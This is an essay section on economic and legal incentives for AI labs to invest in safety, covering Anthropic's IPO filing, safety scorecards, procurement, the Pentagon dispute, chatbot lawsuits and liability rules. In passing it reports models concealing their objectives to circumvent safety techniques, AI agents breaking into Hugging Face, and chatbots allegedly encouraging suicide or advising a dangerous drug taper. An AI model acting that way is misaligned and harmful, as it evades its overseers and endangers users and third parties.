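The sale of Anthropic's own shares gives better evidence. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also said that models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Risks took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of just over 250 in SpaceX's. Safety campaigners published an open letter against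 the sale, and Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day trading began, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares when it went public. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83 and sold far more shares than it had intended. The price ended the first day at $97.17. Before the sale, investors' estimates of the company's fair value had fallen from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November. The Paypers links this fall to a company briefing on its finances and a sharp drop in technology shares, and does not mention safety.

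A long list of risks is weak evidence of anything, since companies include whatever might go wrong, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter points out that long lists are common. Such a list gives neither the probability of each risk nor its cost, so it can't help anyone decide between better monitoring and longer tests. It also covers only dangers to the people buying shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing barely covers the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

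Even attentive investors could hardly reward a single safeguard through the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed 13% lower, a drop of about $190 billion. The $4 billion that would justify the classifier is about a fiftieth of that, too small to notice among an ordinary day's price changes. Shareholders also have little power to insist on safeguards by voting. thezvi explains that Anthropic's founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. This also protects the founders if shareholders want less spending on safety, but it leaves the decision to the founders' judgment.

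### Public scorecards

Users, staff and investors could more easily reward careful labs if they knew which labs were careful. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, tries to inform them with its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies based on published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five other companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that humans cannot control.

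Restaurants offer the best-known test of whether grades change behaviour. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. In a 2003 study, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%.

Later research has weakened the evidence that the grades reduced illness. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness would have declined afterwards in any case, and it declined just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Higher inspection scores may reflect cleaner kitchens, but inspectors may also have become more lenient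 once a point or two could decide whether a restaurant got an A.

AI safety grades have two disadvantages compared with restaurant hygiene grades. The experts behind the AI Safety Index mostly read what companies choose to publish, whereas a hygiene inspector visits the kitchen. A lab can therefore raise its grade by publishing a policy, even if it doesn't follow it. Customers also don't see the grade when they sign up for an AI assistant, unlike diners, who saw the hygiene card at the restaurant door.

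There is no clear public case of a lab adding a safeguard because of its grade. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C. But labs were publishing more about their safety practices anyway, partly because lawmakers in Europe and California had begun to demand it. Grades may influence employees and journalists, who read the details, more than they influence customers, though that is hard to measure.

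A better scorecard could rely on tests by outsiders and appear where people choose a product. It would probably work well for resistance to prompt injection, which protects the customer. But customers who switched because of a grade for weapons screening would be doing so for the sake of strangers. Some of the Americans who deleted ChatGPT in February 2026 did act out of concern for others, but there were too few of them to slow its growth.

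## Procurement by businesses and governments

Large buyers can ask for more than a public grade. In procurement, the buyer states in writing, in advance, what a product must do and what the seller must prove, and rejects offers that fall short. A household buying one kettle takes what is on the shelf, but a hotel chain that needs 5,000 can insist on an automatic shut-off, ask for test results and settle in the contract who pays if a kettle starts a fire. Likewise, a bank that spends millions a year on an AI model can negotiate terms that someone with a $20 subscription cannot.

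The safety measures a buyer asks for depend on whom it has reason to protect. A business mostly buys protection for itself, and a manager who paid extra to protect strangers would have to justify the expense to shareholders. A government wants protection for itself too, but it answers to the public. It could reasonably pay a lab more to screen all customers' requests for help with weapons, since its own citizens are among the possible victims.

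### Why businesses choose a lab

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes businesses already reward safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he told Fortune the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand. He argued that the world also needs such models to avoid disaster. If he is right, a lab could learn much of what it needs to know about safety from its sales to businesses.

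Anthropic is a good test of the claim because it depends on business customers. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, put business customers' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 the year before. Existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

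Safety is unlikely to explain most of that growth. The customers who multiplied their spending had already chosen Anthropic a year earlier, when it had much the same reputation for caution. The main change since then was that the models became more capable, especially at programming. Better resistance to prompt injection may have contributed, since a firm will hesitate to give an agent access to its email if outsiders can hijack the agent. Firms may therefore treat safety as a minimum requirement, ruling out models they don't trust and choosing among the rest by ability and price.

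In 2024, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers. Security and safety was a reason for switching to a new model for 46% of them, price for 44%, performance for 42% and new capabilities for 41%. Those differences are too small to mean much. The survey also put security and safety in one category, which combines firms' worries about leaked files with their surely much rarer worries about biological weapons.

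A year later, Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders and concluded that performance was the main reason for switching. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. An experiment like those on consumer privacy could better separate buyers' motives by offering purchasing managers contracts that differ in price, ability, data protection and weapons screening.

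Businesses also worry about losing access to a model. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), the software executive Jan Karstens recalls that Anthropic was ordered in the summer to block foreign nationals from its top models, and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. The software company Zapier polled 500 US executives, and 47% said their firm would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut down overnight. Such customers may regard a lab that is willing to withdraw a dangerous model as a less dependable supplier.

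Amodei's claim is therefore most convincing for safety that customers notice in daily work, such as an agent's ability to follow instructions and resist hijacking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* assumes that downstream firms will pay for this kind of safety. Anthropic's sales figures are not evidence that businesses also pay for good behaviour in situations that no customer has met.

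### What contracts and certificates check

A business can't inspect a lab's training runs, so it relies on documents that let it hold the lab accountable for properties it can't check itself.

| Document | What the buyer gets | Who checks it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The seller's written answers | Often nobody, until something goes wrong | False or outdated answers |
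| Indemnity | A promise to pay for certain losses | A court, if the parties disagree | Losses to people outside the contract |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Proof of a system for managing AI risks | An outside auditor | How the model behaves |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Proof of safeguards in an AI agent | An outside auditor and testers | How the lab trained the underlying model |

A security questionnaire covers topics such as who can read stored data and how soon the seller will report a breach. The seller supplies the answers, and they help the buyer mainly because the seller could lose the contract or be sued over a false answer. Sachin Panicker of Fulcrum Digital, which builds products on other companies' models, told Business Standard that a firm's control over its AI is limited by how open the model's provider is. He also fears that a model update could change how an agent behaves without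 anyone noticing. A lab's answers to a questionnaire may also go out of date when it replaces the model they describe.

Some answers become promises in the contract. In its contract for schools, for example, Anthropic promises not to train models on customers' content. A school could never detect a violation from the model's outputs, but the written promise gives it a legal claim if a leak or a former employee reveals one.

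An indemnity requires less trust, because the seller agrees to cover the buyer's losses from a stated cause. Large AI suppliers commonly offer one for copyright claims over a model's output. If a lab offered the same for prompt injection and expected 300 claims a year averaging $1 million each, a safeguard that halved the number of successful attacks would save it up to $150 million a year. The lab could use that figure much as it would use a price, and buyers wouldn't need to understand the safeguard. However, standard contracts usually cap what a supplier owes, and the figure would leave out harm to people who have no claim against the lab's customers.

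ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and followed its own procedures. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail, so a lab could hold the certificate whether hijacking attempts succeed against its model 2% or 20% of the time.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links its certificate to insurance, launched it in 2025. Outside testers must attack a certified agent at least every three months, for instance with jailbreaks and prompt injections. The standard also calls for safeguards against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, so it covers some harms to strangers. But the result is only a pass or a fail, so it can't help a lab compare the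 value of spending more on different safeguards.

Larger buyers can demand more. According to ITPro's figures from the prospectus, Anthropic's two largest customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the top five together provided about a quarter. Customers of that size can negotiate their own safeguards, while a firm that spends $100,000 a year will mostly have to accept the standard contract.

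### The Fable 5 data-retention rule

Buyers can also use their bargaining power against a safeguard. Many companies that handle confidential material had zero-data-retention contracts, under which an AI provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after delivering the answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days of retention for all use of these models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned clients that the rule overrode their existing zero-retention agreements, including for access through other companies' cloud platforms.

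The stored data was meant to help Anthropic detect new kinds of cyberattack. An attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking requests, such as asking on Monday for a network scanner and on Thursday for a way to hide its traffic. Someone who can review a month of conversations may find a connection that a classifier may miss because it checks only one conversation at a time.

To limit the risk to customers, Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to delete it after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise. According to its support page, Anthropic also records every instance of human access in a log that reviewers cannot alter, and lets eligible customers manage their own encryption keys. But a law firm or a bank still had to let a supplier start keeping its confidential files. Stored data can leak, so a measure intended to protect other people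 could make the customer slightly less safe.

Anthropic expected the policy to hurt sales. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes a company report that said the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Anthropic also discusses the issue in its prospectus, according to thezvi. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*, a short news digest, reports that the day after the launch, Microsoft told its staff not to use Fable 5 for work, although it resells the model.

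Competitors did not follow, and in August OpenAI announced zero data retention for its most advanced models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Suppose a bank values Fable 5 at $10 million a year and OpenAI's model at $9.8 million, and both cost the same. If the retention rule costs the bank $500,000 a year in legal work and added risk, it will choose OpenAI, even if its data would have helped Anthropic prevent $2 million of harm to others. The bank may agree that the monitoring is useful but prefer that it use other companies' data.

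In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to replace its data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as backing away from the requirement after customers objected. An Anthropic executive told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working on the alternative with customers (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*). According to Metz, more than 100 customers took part, including investment banks and law firms.

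An early version of the system became available in November. Customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but they can store them with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. The cloud provider occasionally runs Anthropic's software for about 15 minutes to scan the data for sophisticated attacks. If the software finds something, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't read the conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for the system and expects the extra storage fees to be negligible.

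The new design should work well against thieves who use a customer's stolen password. It is weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would then receive the details and decide how to respond. Anthropic could still act on the alert, for example by suspending the account, but it would know less about what had happened.

Anthropic learned from customers' objections that many businesses would tolerate monitoring if they kept control of the data, and this led it to design a cheaper system for them. But the customers had no reason to find out how many attacks on other people the new system would miss. Anthropic would have to measure that itself, for instance by running the old and new systems on the same simulated attacks.

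### What governments ask of suppliers

In the US, the main rules for civilian agencies' AI purchases come from two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and sets extra rules for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Before such a use, the agency must test the system and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, keep suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. If it can't, it must stop using the system or get a waiver from its chief AI officer.

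The companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases. Contracts must prevent suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and must make it practical to switch suppliers. Contracts for high-impact uses must also allow the agency to do the required testing and monitoring.

These rules protect people who never chose the AI, such as a pensioner whose claim it helps assess. Few private buyers would have as strong a reason to ask for such protection. But the rules cover only the agency's own use of a system, so a lab could meet all of them and still sell the same model to someone who uses it to attack a hospital. The memoranda also exempt national security systems, where AI failures are among the most dangerous.

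Later federal requirements have had other aims. In December 2025, the budget office issued M-26-04, which directs agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must provide documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's characteristics, which could also help an agency judge safety. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, published a draft clause that would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful purpose. The draft would also bar suppliers from making the system refuse work based on their own discretionary policies. Read literally, this ban could apply to safeguards against misuse as well as to a company's political preferences.

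Canada requires more when software helps make administrative decisions about people. Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must publish an assessment of the system's likely impact. If the system has more than a minor impact, the department must also consult outside experts and publish a summary of their review. A human must make the final decision in the highest-impact cases. The government must also keep the right to examine and test proprietary software, and to let third parties audit it. Experts who test the software can find faults that its supplier didn't disclose or didn't know about.

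California has moved closer to using procurement to protect people who have no part in the purchase. A March 2026 executive order directed state agencies to draft certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against harms such as the spread of child sexual abuse material. A supplier's own explanation is weaker evidence of safety than an outside test.

Government purchases can sometimes change a whole market. In the mid-1980s, when very few cars available to American buyers had airbags, the General Services Administration ordered 5,000 Ford cars with them. The order gave Ford a reason to build a safety feature before most customers were asking for it.

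An AI lab would have less reason to respond to a similar order. Government contracts provided under 1% of Anthropic's revenue. thezvi puts that revenue at $35 billion in the year to September 2026, so 1% would be $350 million. If a fifth of this were profit, giving up all government business would lose the lab $70 million a year. Avoiding that loss wouldn't justify adding the $200 million classifier from the earlier example, but it could justify a cheap safeguard or an outside test.

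### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon has much more influence when it controls what its contractors may use. It showed this in a dispute with Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account, in which the department started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy with agreed limits. In September 2025, the department demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful uses".

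Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Surveillance mainly affects people who have no say in the contract. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control. If he is right, a ban on that use would protect both soldiers and civilians.

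Safety was also an argument for the Pentagon's position, because an army needs reliable equipment, and a weapon that stops during an attack may get soldiers killed. Another argument is democratic, that elected governments should decide how to use military technology within the law, without asking a supplier for permission. Neither side could settle the dispute by offering more money, because they disagreed about who should have the final say.

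On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would treat the company as a supply-chain risk, a label associated with hostile or compromised suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* dates Hegseth's formal decision to 3 March. The Defense Department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

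The label threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth. Companies that sell to the Pentagon also do much other business, and some might find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of only their Pentagon work. In a court filing in March, Anthropic's finance chief said the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That prediction came from a party to the lawsuit, and Anthropic's later growth shows that any losses were small compared with its gains elsewhere. Consumers had meanwhile rewarded Anthropic's refusal with a surge of downloads.

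Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 27 August it won in California, where Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation made under a law on Pentagon purchasing. That law defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract did not qualify. She also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against the company.

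On 25 September, Anthropic lost the other case by two votes to one in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which a risk can come from "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the company's motives. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public views.

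The majority judges relied partly on occasions when Claude had failed to do what government users asked. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, in their view, the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved those refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version after delivery, but the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

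Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds restrictions into its products. She warned that, under the ruling, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a comment by a technology industry association, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty contractors now face.

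The exclusion upheld in Washington stands despite the California victory, unless a court or the government changes it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as binding and to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology, such as inside another company's software. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

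The ruling gives other labs a reason to be careful about what they train into models for the Pentagon. A military customer may see what a lab calls a safeguard, such as a model's refusal, as a defect, and now possibly as a legal risk. The ruling doesn't prevent labs from screening other customers' requests. But a lab that wants defence business may hesitate to add any restriction the Pentagon could dislike, including one that would prevent accidents.

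### When a buyer's requirement makes AI safer

A requirement from one buyer can protect many others, because a lab usually sells much the same model to everyone. If a large bank will sign a contract only if an agent resists at least 98% of attacks in an outside test, the lab will probably build that protection into the model that small shops also use. The bank's demand works because the lab might not have added the protection otherwise, and a tester can check the result. Other customers benefit less when a lab makes a separate version for one buyer, as Anthropic did for the government.

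Many procurement requirements have little effect on safety because every serious supplier already meets them or can meet them with paperwork. If all the leading labs have an ISO 42001 certificate, asking for one does not make any of them more careful, although it may keep out a careless newcomer. A clause requiring the supplier to "use AI responsibly" has even less effect because neither side could say what would breach it.

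Buyers penalise a safeguard when it restricts or burdens them and mostly benefits other people. A lab can sometimes redesign the safeguard to suit them, as Anthropic did with data retention. But the Pentagon objected to the limits themselves, so no redesign could have satisfied it. In such cases the lab has to give up the safeguard or the customer, and its choice will depend on how much business the customer controls.

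A government could also use its purchasing power to make labs safer. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. If a lab had to report escaped agents and stolen models before any defence contractor could use its products, few labs would give up that business to keep an incident secret.

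## Liability and insurance

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. People can sue a lab for harm even if they have no contract with it, and a court sets the amount owed after the harm occurs. For example, a careless driver who injures a cyclist owes the cyclist's medical bills and lost wages, though the two had no prior agreement. A firm that expects to pay for such harm has a reason to prevent it, even if its customers don't care.

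Insurance puts a price on the same harm before it happens. An insurer estimates how likely a claim is and how large it would be, adds its costs and a profit, and charges the total as a premium. Suppose a warehouse owner pays $50,000 a year for fire insurance, and the insurer offers a $20,000 discount if she installs sprinklers that cost $12,000 a year. For a new alarm that costs $3,000 a year, it offers only $1,000 off. She can tell from these offers, without waiting for a fire, that the sprinklers are worth buying and the alarm is not. A lab could use similar offers to choose between monitoring and longer tests.

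### What each liability rule makes a lab compare

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. According to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, the claimant must generally show that the firm owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury. Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

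In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that loss. The classifier in the earlier example cost $200 million a year and prevented $1 billion of expected harm, so a lab without it is negligent by Hand's formula. If the lab expects victims to sue successfully, it will buy the classifier.

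Suppose another $3 billion of expected harm a year remains even with the classifier, and the model earns the lab $2 billion. Under negligence, the lab owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 billion a year, so it holds the model back or looks for further safeguards. Strict liability makes the lab consider whether the model is worth releasing at all. It can also be too harsh, because the lab pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. If users gain $5 billion a year beyond what they pay, society is worse off if the lab holds the model back.

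A court applying negligence must also know which safeguards were available and how well they worked, which is difficult when the defendant developed them recently. Strict liability leaves that assessment to the lab, which knows more. Under either rule, the claimant still has to connect the harm to the lab. Keith reports that this may be harder when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, or when several parties have modified an open model.

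### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known cases concern users in distress. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024, seven months after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its founders. The companies argued that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the lawsuit, but a federal judge rejected this in May 2025 (Reuters, *Google, AI firm settle lawsuit over teen’s suicide linked to chatbot*). *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others, on terms that were not available at the time.

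Other labs could learn from the Garcia case that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but not how much the missing safeguards had cost. The lawsuits may still have changed Character.AI's conduct before the settlement. In autumn 2025, the company said it would stop letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It was also facing public criticism by then, so the lawsuits may be only part of the reason.

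OpenAI faces many similar claims, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents families, announced three more lawsuits in October 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families still in a San Francisco court in December, waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. A December 2025 lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mentally ill man in Connecticut to kill his mother and himself. If such a claim succeeds, a lab will have a financial reason to protect people other than the user.

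Lawsuits can reveal failures that user ratings hide. The parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her medication over about 25 days. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* cites a New York Times report that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. A product team could learn a lot from those conversations, but her parents did not sue until October. She had died around 12 February 2026, and OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from consumer ChatGPT the next day. OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. No court has ruled on the claims.

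State governments have begun to sue for much larger sums. In November 2026, after Florida and eight other states had sued, Oregon demanded at least $2.035 billion from OpenAI for endangering children and misleading their parents. Oregon calculated the sum from the number of children in the state who use or have access to ChatGPT, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). A lab could reduce damages calculated this way by checking ages to keep children out, but not by responding better to a suicidal child.

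Oregon's complaint also cites a figure that would be more useful to a lab. Testers sent the teen version of ChatGPT more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and in 25% of cases it gave no hotline or other source of help. If damages depended on that percentage, OpenAI would save money by lowering it, though it might do so by adding a hotline number to its reply to every sad message.

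### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products. An official would check a lab before any harm occurred, which is closer to regulation than to a victim's claim for damages.

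Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", which a lab would need to know to decide how much monitoring to buy. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own laws on severe AI risks. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, and in November Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, hoped for an agreement in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

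Other bills would make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a claimant could win by proving that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, and could also sue over a failure to warn or a broken warranty, or under strict liability. The alternative-design test would be useful to a lab because it compares the model with a specific safer version, such as the same chatbot with a crisis safeguard.

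In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable for failing to add reasonable safeguards against hacking if they knew, or had reason to know, what an agent could do (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The words "had reason to know" matter because, if developers were liable only for dangers they knew about, a lab could protect itself by not testing its agents.

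Labs can use contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes a large provider's terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, such a shift leaves safety spending unchanged because the lab's fees adjust. In practice, a small customer may be unable to judge the model or pay for the harm, and then neither side has enough reason to prevent it. Someone who never signed the contract can still sue the lab. The AI LEAD Act would make clauses unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

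### When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

Even a perfectly informed court can't collect more than a firm has. A firm that can't pay the full damages is called judgment-proof, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such firms have less incentive to take care. Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. It would save society an expected $10 billion a year. But a firm worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard would save the firm at most an expected $1 billion a year. If the safeguard costs $3 billion a year, the firm will not buy it, even under strict liability, and society will lose a net gain of $7 billion a year.

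Such a firm also has no financial reason to distinguish between a $1 trillion accident and a $10 trillion one, since either would ruin it. If it had to choose between two safeguards, one against each accident, and each cut the risk of its accident by 0.1 percentage points, it would choose the cheaper one.

A negligence rule can work better here, because a careful firm escapes liability. If courts held the firm liable for any catastrophe that happened without the safeguard, leaving it out would cost the firm an expected $10 billion a year (1% of $1 trillion), so it would pay the $3 billion for the safeguard. But courts normally also ask whether the missing safeguard would have prevented the accident, and this one would have prevented only one catastrophe in ten. Victims with only that statistic as evidence could not show that the safeguard would probably have saved them, so the firm might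 owe nothing.

Harms on this scale have happened without AI. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the US. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi, which is barely enough to cover Katrina. Most of its market value rests on expected profits, which might vanish after a catastrophe. If they did, shareholders would lose that value, which gives them a reason to be careful, but victims could not collect it.

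Character.AI is a small example of this problem. Investors once valued the company at $1 billion, but it went bankrupt in October 2026 after revenue problems and lawsuits over the deaths of minors (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Disney is to buy some of its assets for $20 million (KSTE, 2026, *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million*). A family with a new claim would probably have to share what is left with other creditors. Garcia had also sued Google, which could easily afford to pay.

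### Making other labs pay the rest

Friedman proposes that if a lab causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier labs should cover the rest. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies. When one fails, its surviving competitors help pay its customers.

With five labs worth $1 trillion each, as much as $5 trillion would be at stake. The safeguard that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $5 billion a year to the industry, more than its cost of $3 billion. The lab that needs the safeguard would gain only $1 billion from it, so the other four would have to contribute at least $2 billion or press the lab to buy it. Friedman expects labs to do this through safety agreements, outside audits and a joint insurance fund like those of large law firms. He suggests an antitrust exemption to remove legal doubt about such cooperation,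 but Hawley has rejected such exemptions for AI companies.

Sharing liability might tempt a lab to take more risks at its rivals' expense. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the lab has used up its own money, which leaves its incentive to be careful as strong as before. His suggestion for dividing the liability is less convincing. Each lab's share would depend on its riskiness, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. A new safeguard changes none of these, so the formula would reward labs for being small rather than safe. Results from outside tests would be a better basis if they were reliable enough.

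The proposal also depends on courts finding the first lab liable. If they rarely did, its rivals would have little to fear.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested charging labs for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages based on the risk the lab took. Suppose the failure behind the $10 trillion catastrophe is 100 times as likely to cause a limited accident. A safeguard that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would then lower the chance of the limited accident by 10 points. If each limited accident cost the lab $100 billion in punitive damages, the safeguard would save the lab $10 billion a year, as much as the safeguard is worth to society. A lab worth $1 trillion could pay such damages, so it would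 have a reason to buy the safeguard.

The proposal works only if a catastrophe would be preceded by smaller incidents that the same safeguard would prevent. A model that behaved well until it could do great damage would cause no such incidents first. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of harm that didn't happen. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, a jury would have had to estimate how likely the agents had been to do something much worse, and experts' estimates would probably have differed by a factor of 100 or more. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm, so awarding $100 billion for an accident that did $10 million of damage would almost certainly require a change in the law. The proposal would also give labs more reason to hide near misses.

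### Taxes on expected harm

A tax that a lab pays before releasing a model does not depend on whether the lab could survive a catastrophe. If a safeguard lowered the tax by $10 billion, a lab that could install it for $3 billion would do so, and one that would need $12 billion would rightly decline.

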